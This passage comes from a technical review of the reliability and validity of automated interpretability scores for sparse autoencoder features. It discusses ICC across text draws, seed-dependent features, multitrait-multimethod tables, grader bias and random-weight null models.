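For detection, the ICC is low mainly because the features' scores barely differ. Within each draw on Pythia, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.05 and 0.06. With ten active and ten inactive texts, one changed judgement moves a score by 0.05, so a typical feature was about one judgement away from the average. With an ICC of 0.18, this implies that a score typically changed by about 0.05 between draws, while lasting differences between features were only about 0.02.

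In the wording experiment, a typical detection score also changed by a little under 0.05 from one version to the next. The ICC was 0.82 instead of 0.18 mostly because the scores were twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The two experiments used different samples of features and different ways of choosing texts, which may explain the difference in spread.

Simulation scores are noisy in this study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that Pythia feature 2208 received nearly the same explanation in all five draws. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation barely changed, the variation in the simulation score must come from the texts.

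Some of this noise looks like an artifact of the experiment. The average simulation score of all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature's texts had been sampled independently at random, the average of 239 features should have moved by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus ranged from 0.46 to −0.13, and the five draws ranked in the same order as for Pythia. The features in a draw must therefore have had something in common, perhaps because the same random numbers picked the same positions in every feature's list of 100 texts.

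These shared shifts also explain how an ICC estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true share of variance. They add to the variation within each feature but not to the differences between features, which lowers the estimate. Without them, the published averages and standard deviations would imply an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, both still very poor.

This instability may not come from OpenAI's original token-by-token simulation score. The ETH paper describes its own score as token-by-token too, but its printed prompt is for one number per text. A correlation over a handful of texts is bound to vary more than one over hundreds of tokens.

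### Which features come out on top

People often use scores to pick features, for example to find a few that are clear enough to steer a model's behaviour. The ETH team therefore checked whether the same features scored highest each time. It took the ten highest-scoring features from each of two runs, calculated the IoU of the two lists, and divided it by the IoU expected from random lists. The team calls this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance.

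The lifts can also be expressed as numbers of shared features. Two random lists of ten from about 240 features share 0.4 features on average. For Pythia, the top-ten lists from two draws of texts shared about 0.3 features when scored by simulation, 0.9 by detection and 2.3 by fuzzing. So picking the ten best features by simulation score, then picking again with new texts, would probably give ten different features. When only the wording changed, about seven of the ten stayed the same for simulation and nine for detection.

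A decent ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia when the explainer changed, but the two explainers' top tens shared only about one feature. Ties may be part of the reason, since detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features near the top have the same score.

### Pipeline against architecture

Papers that propose a new type of SAE often use these scores to show that its features are easier to interpret. The ETH team compared the standard type with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

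The team then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the SAE type and how much from the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording. The SAE type accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. The exception was detection on Apertus, where its share was 15% in the appendix and 11% in the main text. The draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity scores. The corpus was the largest source of variation in detection scores.

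These percentages are shares of the variation from the five sources, not of all variation, because they add up to 100% without counting differences between features. The paper's headline comparison also sets the sum of four sources against a single source, which makes it more likely that the pipeline's share will be larger.

The differences between SAE types were also inconsistent. On Pythia, Matryoshka features scored 0.44 standard deviations below those from standard SAEs on simulation, but the two were level on fuzzing. The paper calls all the differences on Apertus small, but in its table BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two types 0.62, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The type of SAE may sometimes matter, but a single run on one corpus is weak evidence that it does.

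### An average can be stable when its parts are not

The results of a second study, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), seem much more favourable. The study examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. One of its tests has a language model explain 1,000 randomly chosen features, has another predict from each explanation which texts activate the feature, and reports the average score. Chanin ran this test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, which changed the choice of features as well as other random steps. Across the runs, the average score had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the mean. Three other SAEs gave similarly stable results.

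From this Chanin works out how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before a single run of each can establish it. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% confidence rises to 2.78:

2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs would therefore be more than seed noise.

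This is compatible with the ETH results because the average of n independent scores varies √n times less than a single score. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.004 for the average corresponds to about 0.13 for a single feature's score. This spread combines lasting differences between features with noise, and the average would be just as stable if all of it were noise. A stable benchmark average is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are reliable. In the ETH data, for example, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia, although the ICC for individual features was 0.18.

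Chanin also repeated the test with the same 1,000 features in every run. This stops lasting differences between features from making the average vary between runs, so comparing the two versions gives a rough estimate of the ICC. For the main SAE, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. The variance therefore fell by about three quarters, which suggests an ICC of about 0.75. But for another SAE, the standard deviation was 0.003 in both versions, which suggests an ICC of 0. With five runs and figures rounded to three decimals, the data are too imprecise to determine the ICC. Chanin attributes the remaining noise to the language models, so the comparison may also miss much of the variation that a new sample of texts would add.

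In the ETH study, the simulation scores of all features in a draw shifted together, so their average was unstable too. Using more features would not have helped, because averaging only removes errors that are independent.

A reliable difference between two trained SAEs also does not show that one design is better. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds, and scored them at several points during training. The variant accounted for 16% of the variance in the automated interpretability score, the training seed for 11%, and the point in training for 72%. Chanin treats a variant share between 10% and 20% as weak evidence of a real difference, since pure noise would exceed 10% about 2% of the time. The best variant was not the same for all three seeds. To compare similar designs, a researcher therefore has to repeat the training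 as well as the scoring.

### Training the SAE again

All of the ICCs above come from rescoring the same features. But each feature belongs to one particular SAE, and another SAE trained on the same data from a different random start may not contain it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs to make the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two smaller ones trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.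 Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

A feature can have a good explanation and still not recur in another SAE. One feature in a Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the point, but features that recurred scored higher on average.

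The 30% figure depends on the SAE and on the definition of a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, with the same cut-off of 0.7, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

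The stable features in their study had higher detection scores and 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their lower activity.

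Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs cover much the same region of the space of possible activity but divide it along different directions, so unstable doesn't mean random. Similarly, two people can lay grids over the same floor at different angles. Neither grid is wrong, but a line in one may have no counterpart in the other.

A label can be accurate for one feature of one SAE, and it remains useful as long as people keep using that SAE. But differences between training runs weaken the idea that the SAE has listed the features the model really has. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify, for example, that a model never lies. A single SAE can't provide such a list if another run would find many interpretable features that the first SAE lacks.

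Nobody seems to know yet how often a label would carry over to the matching feature in another SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features has the same effect. On the image model DINOv2, a larger share pass in layer 11 than in layer 6. But the paper leaves open whether a feature that passes keeps its label, because testing that would require more detailed annotations of object parts and textures.

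### How many draws would be enough?

Averaging several scores makes them more reliable. If the draws are independent, averaging k of them divides the variance within features by k and leaves the variance between features as it was. Psychologists know the result as the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single score has reliability ρ, the average of k scores has reliability

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives the number of draws needed for a chosen R:

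k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

For detection on Pythia, ρ is 0.178. To reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for good reliability, a researcher needs

k = (0.75 × 0.822) / (0.178 × 0.25) ≈ 13.9

or 14 draws. Fuzzing on Pythia would need 6 draws, and detection on Apertus, with an ICC of 0.071, would need 40. For simulation and purity, the measured ICCs across draws are below zero, so the formula gives no answer.

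Each draw in the ETH study used only about 20 texts for detection, so fourteen draws amount to about 280 texts. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature, the equivalent of ten draws. If most of the noise comes from the scoring texts, the formula predicts a reliability of about 0.68 for a test of that size. The very low ICCs are thus partly due to very small tests, and larger tests would be a straightforward remedy.

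The formula assumes that the draws share nothing except the feature. If every draw comes from the 100 strongest activations, averaging more draws makes the score more precise for strong activations but gives no information about weak ones.

### A ceiling on the agreement between two scores

Unreliable scores also make it difficult to find out whether two methods measure the same thing. Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then

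observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The true correlation can't be greater than 1. For detection and fuzzing on Pythia, with reliabilities of 0.178 and 0.349 across draws, the highest correlation to expect is therefore

√(0.178 × 0.349) ≈ 0.25

On Apertus, noise would limit the correlation between single-draw detection and fuzzing scores to about 0.11, even if both measured exactly the same property. On Pythia, a correlation of 0.2 is close to the highest value that the noise allows, but a researcher might take it to mean that the two scores measure different things. Averaging 14 draws of each score would raise the limit on Pythia to about 0.81.

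The correlation between two scores can exceed the ceiling if their errors are not independent. When both scores use the same texts, an unusually easy set may raise both and inflate the correlation. A comparison between metrics is easier to interpret if each metric uses its own texts and the researcher reports both reliabilities.

### A stability check and its limits

The ETH team proposes running a stability check before interpreting differences between scores. Researchers choose one factor to vary, by default the draw of texts, repeat the scoring several times, and calculate the ICC and the lift of the top features. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its lift is at least 2. The team warns against an easier check that only compares the wording of the explanations, because nearly identical explanations can get very different scores, as happened with feature 2208.

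The lift requirement is very easy to meet. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of about 2.6. Choosing individual features requires a much stricter standard, such as seven or eight shared features out of ten. The result also depends on which factor changes. In the ETH data, simulation passes comfortably when only the wording changes but fails when the texts change.

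The team also offers a checklist for papers that report such scores:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject area |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift of the top features, or both |

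Following the list would make papers much easier to compare. But it leaves out the model that does the scoring, which the ETH team kept fixed and which other studies have found to matter. It also leaves out the number of inactive texts and whether they were random or hard negatives. For SAEs, the number of training seeds would be worth adding.

A score can be repeatable and still be wrong. For example, the half-wrong label "year 2000 and 2001" would probably get a near-perfect simulation score on repeated draws.

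Chanin found a real case of this in another SAEBench test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing the features tied to one category, such as a profession, damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. When the test removes 500 features, its result varies by only 2.8% between seeds, but the result gets worse the longer an SAE trains. Chanin also checked several of the tests against a synthetic model whose true features are known. The automated interpretability score could not be included, because the synthetic features have no text for a language model to explain.

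## Do different ways of grading the same explanation agree?

Because a repeatable score can still be wrong, researchers also compare it with scores from other methods. But two scores can agree because both measure the quality of an explanation or because both share a fault. A table from psychology helps tell these cases apart.

### Two properties, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test score reflects both the property being measured and the method used to measure it. They discuss data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children's ratings may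 mostly have reflected a general impression of each classmate.

To detect this, a researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlates everything with everything. Suppose the properties are a feature's faithfulness (how much the model's output depends on it) and its readability (how easily people can understand it). A language model rates both, and a formula also calculates both from the model's activity. These invented correlations have reliabilities in brackets:

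| | Faithfulness, rated | Readability, rated | Faithfulness, calculated | Readability, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Readability, rated | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness, calculated | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Readability, calculated | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.90) |

Two measures of the same property should correlate clearly even if their methods differ, and here they do, at 0.40. This correlation should also be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither property nor method, which is 0.10. Campbell and Fiske add that it should be higher than the correlation between different properties measured by the same method. The ratings fail this requirement, because the two ratings correlate at 0.50. A researcher who had only the ratings might conclude that readable features tend to be faithful. (A further requirement, that the properties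 relate to each other in the same way under every method, needs at least three properties.)

A simple model shows how much the method contributes. Let v be the share of each score's variance that comes from the property, m the share that comes from the method, and φ the correlation between the two properties. If v is the same for all four scores, the expected correlations are:

- same property, different methods: v
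- different properties, different methods: φv
- different properties, same method: φv + m

In the table, v is 0.40 and φv is 0.10. For the ratings, m is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, the same as v, so the ratings depend as much on the language model's habits as on the property. For the calculated scores, m is only 0.05.

Campbell and Fiske also describe a continuum from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). If two language models agree on the same detection task, their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability.

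### The table applied to language models

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built such a table for 200 neurons and SAE features, mainly from the small language model Pythia-70M. They measured faithfulness by removing a feature's activity or altering it slightly, then recording how the model's output changed. They measured readability by the similarity in meaning among the words that most activate the feature (input readability) or that the feature makes more likely as output (output readability). They also included a simulation score based on OpenAI's pipeline.

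Before comparing the measures, they dropped four with a reliability below 0.9: the simulation score, one faithfulness measure based on very small changes, and two readability measures that count how often words occur together. That left six faithfulness measures and four readability measures.

The faithfulness measures had Kendall correlations of about 0.5 with each other and 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures. A Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.5 means they order three quarters of the pairs the same way. Agreement was higher between measures that altered the activity in the same way or recorded the same kind of change in the output, so some of the agreement came from the shared methods.

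The low correlations between faithfulness and readability are weaker evidence than they seem. No method in the study measured both properties, so the measures had little reason to agree. The study measured input and output readability with the same two formulas, so comparing those is a better test. They correlated at less than 0.15, so a feature with triggers that are easy to understand may have effects that are hard to understand.

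Dropping the simulation score may have been too strict. Its correlation with human ratings of input readability was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the best measure that was kept. Noise lowers such correlations, so a less noisy version would probably have matched the human ratings even more closely. A score can measure the right property even if it is too noisy to be reliable for any one feature.

### High simulation scores, moderate F1

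The best-known disagreement, from 2023, concerns GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 were active on only 64% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit their explanations. To test the other direction, the team searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered it.

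The explanations had an average F1 of 0.56. Their average recall was 0.50, so on average half of the text that activated a neuron did not match its explanation. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 neurons, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1.

The two scores use different texts and treat weak activations differently. F1 counted any activation above zero, while a simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. An explanation that covers only strong activations can therefore do well on simulation but have low recall.

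The −0.1 does not show that the two scores are unrelated in general, because the sample contains only high scorers. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults, but hardly at all among people between 180 and 182 centimetres tall. If ρ is the correlation among all neurons, and u is the spread of simulation scores in the sample divided by their spread among all neurons, then in the simplest case the sample's correlation is

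r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Suppose the simulation scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 among all neurons and 0.04 among neurons scoring above 0.8, so u is 0.2. A correlation of 0.6 among all neurons would then shrink to about 0.15 in the sample.

With 300 neurons, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with true values from about −0.21 to 0.01. So an explanation with a simulation score of 0.95 probably has no higher F1 than one with a score of 0.82. But we can infer little from this result about whether an explanation scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2. When the team paired neurons with explanations at random, the average F1 was 0.00. Random explanations would presumably also score near zero on simulation, so the two scores must agree to some extent over the full range.

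Chanin found a similar pattern when ranking whole SAEs instead of explanations. The SAEBench metrics gave broadly similar rankings of four SAEs that differed strongly in architecture and in the number of features active at once, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka variants described earlier, the average was only 0.08. Even two versions of the same test, one training a classifier on a single SAE feature and the other on ten, gave rankings that correlated at −0.4. Most of these metrics involve no written explanations, but the same caution applies to grading explanations. Metrics that agree on large differences may be useless for choosing between close competitors, which is what people usually want them for.

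### Which scores go together

Studies that do not select high scorers find much more agreement. Paulo and colleagues calculated several scores for the same 800 explanations of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. For a smaller set of 81 explanations, people also rated how well each one fitted a number of texts. These are the rank correlations:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | |
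| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Simulation probably agrees more with fuzzing than with detection because detection doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues also used embedding scoring, which compares the meaning of the explanation with that of whole texts. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with detection but only 0.28 with simulation.

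Some of the disagreement also comes from the language model that does the grading. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator for 100 features, the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

The same explanation can score high on one method and low on another because the methods test different things. One explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing grader only had to recognise that the marked text was a web address, but the simulator also had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature. Another explanation, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It fit the marked words, but nearly every English sentence contains such a verb, so it did little to help the grader tell which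 sentences activated the feature.

Whether this is a fault of the score depends on what the score is used for. Campbell and Fiske point out that what one researcher treats as an unwanted effect of the method may be what another wants to measure. Simulation or fuzzing is the better choice for someone who needs to know which token activates a feature, but someone who wants to sort documents may not care about the token.

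*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports another comparison with human judgement. Its test, intruder detection, uses no written explanation. A person or a language model sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. People averaged 64% accuracy on 105 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing.

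Human accuracy on a feature correlated at 0.77 with the fuzzing score of its explanation and at 0.48 with the detection score. The higher correlation seems to favour fuzzing, but some of the difference may come from layout. The human task and fuzzing both mark certain tokens in each text, and detection does not.

The human evidence is also limited. The raters were the paper's authors, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature. On 56 of the features, the accuracies of four strong language models correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with human accuracy and at 0.80 to 0.90 with each other. Noise in the human scores may account for much of this gap, since the models saw 100 sets per feature, but the models could also share tendencies that people lack.

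All these correlations are computed across different features, and some features are much easier to explain than others. Two scores could agree perfectly about which features are easy to explain and still disagree about which of two labels for the same feature is better. This is a serious possibility because the scores also correlate with intruder detection, which uses no explanations and so can't measure how good an explanation is.

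Testing whether scores agree about explanations requires comparing several explanations of the same feature. Paulo and colleagues published two such comparisons, described earlier, for the features about "buffer" and about food. Fuzzing and detection ranked the same label first both times, which is encouraging, but the team chose these cases as illustrations.

### Four measures for different faults

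If scores disagree because they respond to different faults, researchers can use the pattern of scores as a diagnosis. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four measures for this purpose, all between 0 and 1:

- Clarity is high if new texts written from the description activate the unit more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if existing texts that express the concept activate the unit more strongly than existing texts that don't.
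- Purity is high if the texts that activate the unit most strongly nearly all express the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the unit's activity makes the model write about the concept more often.

A language model writes the new texts and judges whether a text expresses the concept. Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUC − 1|, so they are 0 if the unit's activations on the two groups of texts overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate. Purity is the average precision over all activation cut-offs. It treats the unit as a detector of the concept, so this precision corresponds to recall as defined earlier. To measure faithfulness, the procedure multiplies the unit's activity by various factors. If the model containing the unit mentions the concept in 10% of its texts with the unit at zero, and in 28% at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10),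 or 0.20.

Puri and colleagues give four examples of what the first three measures can reveal:

| Problem | Low measures |
|---|---|
| The label is "belt", but the feature responds to having something "under one's belt" | Clarity |
| The feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The label fits the feature's main concept, but the feature also responds to others | Purity |
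| The label is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

The explanation "belt" is also too broad, but its responsiveness and purity are high. Perhaps few of the sampled texts mention ordinary belts, so the mistake shows up only in the newly written ones. Clarity is therefore much like the precision test that uses sentences from GPT-3.5.

The measures can also rank methods differently. Descriptions based on words a feature makes more likely had the highest faithfulness of four methods, at 0.29, but the lowest clarity, at 0.38. Descriptions that the team's own pipeline generated from strongly activating texts had a clarity of 0.57 and a faithfulness of 0.21. Averaging the four measures would hide this difference, which comes from the evidence each method uses.

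Puri and colleagues also checked published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. This group also has a restricted range, but that can't explain the result because the comparison is with all sampled neurons. For the same neurons, the team's own pipeline produced descriptions with slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute this difference to the model that generated the published descriptions, which was trained on descriptions chosen for their high simulation scores. In their view, that score is closer to clarity and doesn't account for the other two measures.

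FADE's clarity and responsiveness scores may miss some labels that are too broad, because AUC often did not fall in the extra-labels test. Responsiveness and purity also exclude texts that the language model judges to express the concept only partially. In one test, GPT-4o judged that 24,766 texts partially expressed the concept and 19,716 clearly expressed it. The excluded texts probably include many of the near misses that would show a label is imprecise.

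### When the explainer and the grader share habits

Most of the scores in these comparisons depend on a language model's judgement, and often the same model wrote the explanations. Campbell and Fiske call the resulting problem shared method variance. If the explainer and the grader share a blind spot, a wrong explanation can score highly on several tests.

Puri and colleagues give an example of such a blind spot. When a language model labels a feature that responds to a concept in German, it may name the language, but leave it out when the feature responds to the same concept in English. Suppose a feature responds only to English greetings and the explainer labels it "greetings". A grader with the same tendency will test the label with English greetings, all of which will activate the feature. Detection, fuzzing and clarity could all give the label excellent scores, although it is wrong about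 every other language.

An experiment by Parkhamchuk and Payne raises the possibility that graders prefer a certain style of explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained 27 features of Gemma 2 2B with Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, and again as an agent that could run experiments on each feature. Human interpretability researchers also explained the features, with tools for testing prompts and changing a feature's activity. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did the grading. These are the average scores in percent:

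| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The human explanation had the best score for only one feature. For another feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better because those explanations cover weaker activations and effects on the model's output. They think the added detail makes an explanation harder for the grader to apply.

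The embedding scores fit this interpretation, since the human explanations are almost level on them. Embedding scoring compares meanings and doesn't require a grader to apply a detailed rule. But it may be too crude to separate good explanations from bad ones. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

A less troubling possibility is that the experts scored low because they wrote for five criteria, including readability and effects on the output, while detection and fuzzing measure only how well an explanation predicts activity. One expert explained that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That may be true and useful, but it gives a grader little help in picking out the activating texts. It scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The low scores could therefore measure prediction correctly and still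 be a bad guide to which explanation people should use. No independent test established that the experts' explanations were more accurate.

Paulo and colleagues found no comparable gap. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, explanations by Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored similarly. If that result is typical, a grader's bias toward its own style can't be very strong, though Claude is the more capable model and might have scored higher with a neutral grader.

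A direct test would have two models explain the same features and grade both sets of explanations. Suppose these are the average scores:

| | Graded by model A | Graded by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by model A | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Explained by model B | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Model A's explanations score 0.10 higher than model B's when A grades, and the two score the same when B grades. Half of the difference between these two gaps, 0.05, is the average advantage a model's explanations get when that model grades them. This design can't reveal habits that both models share, perhaps from learning on similar text. Detecting those habits requires a test that doesn't use a language model as a judge, such as counting activations on texts that people have annotated.

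### What correlations cannot establish

Some psychologists think that even a good multitrait-multimethod table is the wrong kind of evidence for validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want validity research to examine how the attribute produces the score instead of what the score correlates with. Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists still spent much of their effort on "eyeballing correlation matrices", as they had in the 1950s.

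Suppose detection and fuzzing scores both rise when a feature responds to a single common word, because such features are easy for a language model to grade. The two scores would then correlate across features even if neither fell when an explanation was wrong. Adding more scores with the same weakness would increase the apparent agreement without testing the explanations any better. Correlations are more useful for finding problems. If two reliable scores supposedly measure the same property but hardly correlate, at least one of them measures something else.

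Agreement scores are easier to test causally than most psychological tests, because a researcher can change an explanation on purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels or doubled their number, then checked whether the score fell. They kept the features, texts and formula the same, so any fall in the score came from the changed labels. This is close to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues call for.

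Such evidence is harder to get when the score measures the feature itself, as when someone claims that one SAE has more interpretable features than another. A researcher can rewrite a label in a minute, but nobody knows how to make a feature more interpretable without changing anything else about it.

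## Does the score fall when there is nothing learned to explain?

Researchers can, however, easily destroy whatever training put into a feature by replacing part of the system with random values. They then repeat the labelling and scoring to see whether the score falls. The randomised version, called a null model, shows what score to expect without learning, much as a placebo group shows how many patients recover without the drug.

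A high score is evidence of learning only if it is less common without learning. By Bayes' rule, observing a high score multiplies the odds that a feature reflects something learned by

P(high score if learned) / P(high score if not learned)

If 80% of learned features and 20% of unlearned ones score high, a high score quadruples the odds that a feature was learned. If 80% of both score high, a high score doesn't change those odds.

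Researchers have randomised three different things, and each test answers its own question:

| What they randomise | What it means if the score stays high |
|---|---|
| The pairing of labels and units | The score doesn't depend on whether the label fits |
| The weights of the language model | The score doesn't depend on what the language model learned |
| The feature dictionary | The score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |

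A score can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Labels from the wrong neuron

Agreement scores fall sharply when labels are assigned at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that random pairing lowered the average F1 from 0.56 to zero in GPT-2 XL, so the original score, though disappointing as a measure of accuracy, was clearly not due to chance. Detection and fuzzing scores also fall to about the level of guessing when labels are random.

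This is the easiest of the three tests to pass. A randomly chosen label is usually far from correct, such as "days of the week" for a neuron that responds to colours, so passing gives little evidence of how the score rates labels that are nearly right.

The score of a null model can also rise when the scoring method becomes more flexible. The GPT-2 XL study also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations. It trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the activity of the whole group whether a text fits the explanation. For comparison, it did the same with neurons picked at random from a layer. The last column applies the same correction as Cohen's kappa, (F1 − random F1) / (1 − random F1):

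| Neurons | F1, random neurons | F1, matching neurons | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 2, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The F1 of the matching neurons is higher with 16 neurons than with one, but 16 arbitrary neurons do almost as well because the probe can combine many weak signals. The higher F1 alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation fits 16 neurons better than one. Any score with a trained component needs a null model with the same component.

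### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the activity of the normal model and of three versions without its learned computation:

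- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step

They also included a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token. The same word then had a different vector each time it occurred, so the model's activity had no consistent relation to the text.

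The team sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and grade the explanations. It measured fuzzing by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The pattern also held when the team trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, and when it varied dictionary size and sparsity for one of the smaller models.

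Overlapping curves do not prove that the scores are equal. If individual features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, as Chanin's benchmark results imply, the difference between two averages of 100 features has a standard error of about 0.018. A true gap of 0.03 at one layer could easily go unnoticed. But a gap that small would make the score a very weak sign of learning.

The result doesn't hold equally for all models. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' smaller models, the randomised versions also scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as model size increased.

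Dictionary size may be part of the reason. The team gave every SAE 64 features per dimension of the model's activity, or 32,768 for the smallest Pythia and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest dictionaries have room for several features per token, while the smallest have too few for one each. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that features are more specific in larger SAEs and therefore easier to classify.

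### True labels for an untrained network

It may seem odd that a network without any training has features that a language model can explain. One answer is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active features out of many possible ones:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where most of the z are zero on any given text. If the layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random numbers, the result is

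Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few z are active on the same texts. An SAE that recovers them will have features with the same triggers as before, so the same labels will fit.

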